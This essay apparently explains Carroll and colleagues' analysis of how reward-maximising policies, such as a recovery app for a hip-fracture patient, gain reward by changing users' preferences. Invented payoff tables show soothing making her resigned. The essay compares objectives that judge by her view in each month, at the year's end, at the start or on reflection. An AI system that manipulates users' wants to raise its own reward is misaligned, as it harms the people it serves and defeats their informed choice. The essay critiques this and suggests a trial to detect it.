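Suppose a woman who has broken her hip uses a recovery app. She may be hopeful and want above all to walk to the shops again, or resigned and want only to be comfortable at home. Each month the app can encourage exercise, soothe her by telling her that losing mobility is normal at her age, or do nothing. A month of exercise makes her hopeful the next month, a month of soothing makes her resigned, and doing nothing doesn't change her outlook. She would rate each month as follows.

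| Her outlook | Exercise | Soothing | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Resigned | 3 | 9 | 7 |

If she starts out hopeful, a year of exercise scores 6 each month, for a total of 72. A year of soothing scores 2 in the first month and 9 in each of the other eleven, for a total of 101. The policy therefore selects soothing, which makes her stop wanting to walk, and by the end of the year she is sincerely satisfied.

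Over two months, exercise would score 12 and soothing 11, but over three months soothing would score 20 and exercise 18. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified setting with two states of mind and a one-way change between them. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change, a policy that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. A shorter horizon might avoid this, but in medicine it favours drugs that work at once and then fade.

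Shortening the planning horizon doesn't remove every bad incentive. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns a reward immediately but loses trust later, so only a program that plans ahead avoids it. A short-sighted policy would likewise favor a sedative that pleases a patient tonight but leaves her sleeping worse next month.

### Whose judgement should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. The hip patient shows what several of them would do.

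| Whose view the policy satisfies | If she starts hopeful | If she starts resigned |
|---|---|---|
| Her view in each month | Soothing | Soothing |
| Her view at the end of the year | Soothing | Soothing |
| Her view at the start | Exercise | Soothing |
| Her considered view, assumed to be hopeful | Exercise | Exercise |
| Both views, each compared with doing nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Judging the whole year by her final view is the worst choice, because the policy determines what that view will be. Under that rule, soothing scores higher even over a single month, 9 to 6.

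Her initial preferences protect her if she starts out hopeful. If she joins the app in the week after her fall, when she is frightened and low, the policy will treat what she wants then as what she will always want, and keep her resigned. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking her again later may not help, since by then the app has shaped her answer. Carroll and colleagues also show that relying on initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a program serves a man's greatest ambition, which is to be a poet, by turning him into a poet who hates being one.

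Another proposal is to use the preferences she would have had without the app. This avoids lock-in if people's spirits naturally recover, but it gives no weight to the app's helping her recover sooner. A stricter version forbids the app from changing her outlook at all, which would rule out much useful therapy along with the manipulation.

Considered preferences, the ones she would have if she knew the facts and had reflected on them, seem to me the best of these standards, but somebody has to work out what they are. If the fracture has healed so badly that no exercise will help, the same table could describe a patient learning to accept a permanent disability, and soothing would be the humane choice. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can reverse our judgement even when the mathematics stays the same. The answer depends on medical facts about her hip and on her own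 values, so the designers can't settle it for all patients in advance.

The last rule in the table allows only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing from every point of view. Exercise is worse than doing nothing from the resigned patient's point of view, and soothing is worse from the hopeful patient's, so the app does nothing. This avoids manipulation, but it also means the clinic gets no benefit from the app.

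### Has this happened in health care?

The paper by Carroll and colleagues uses small invented examples and no patient data. It cites flattering chatbots and clickbait as real cases of the same kind of influence, but neither is a treatment policy. I know of no trial that has measured whether a learned treatment policy changed what its patients wanted.

Lowering patients' expectations would do little to increase the rewards of most adherence systems in use or on trial, because those rewards depend on doses, steps or answered calls. ADAPT, the planned exercise trial, comes closer to rewarding such influence, because its reward is a rating of how people feel about being active. Changing that feeling is the trial's stated purpose, which participants can agree to when they join. The risk would be greater if a policy could converse with patients and learned from satisfaction ratings or from preference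 weights that it updated at every visit.

A clinic could test whether a policy changes patients' preferences by asking them about the same trade-offs before treatment and a year later, in a group that uses the policy and a randomly chosen group that doesn't. If only the first group comes to care less about walking, the policy has probably changed their minds. It would be up to the patients to judge whether it should have, and they would need to hear their original answers to do so.
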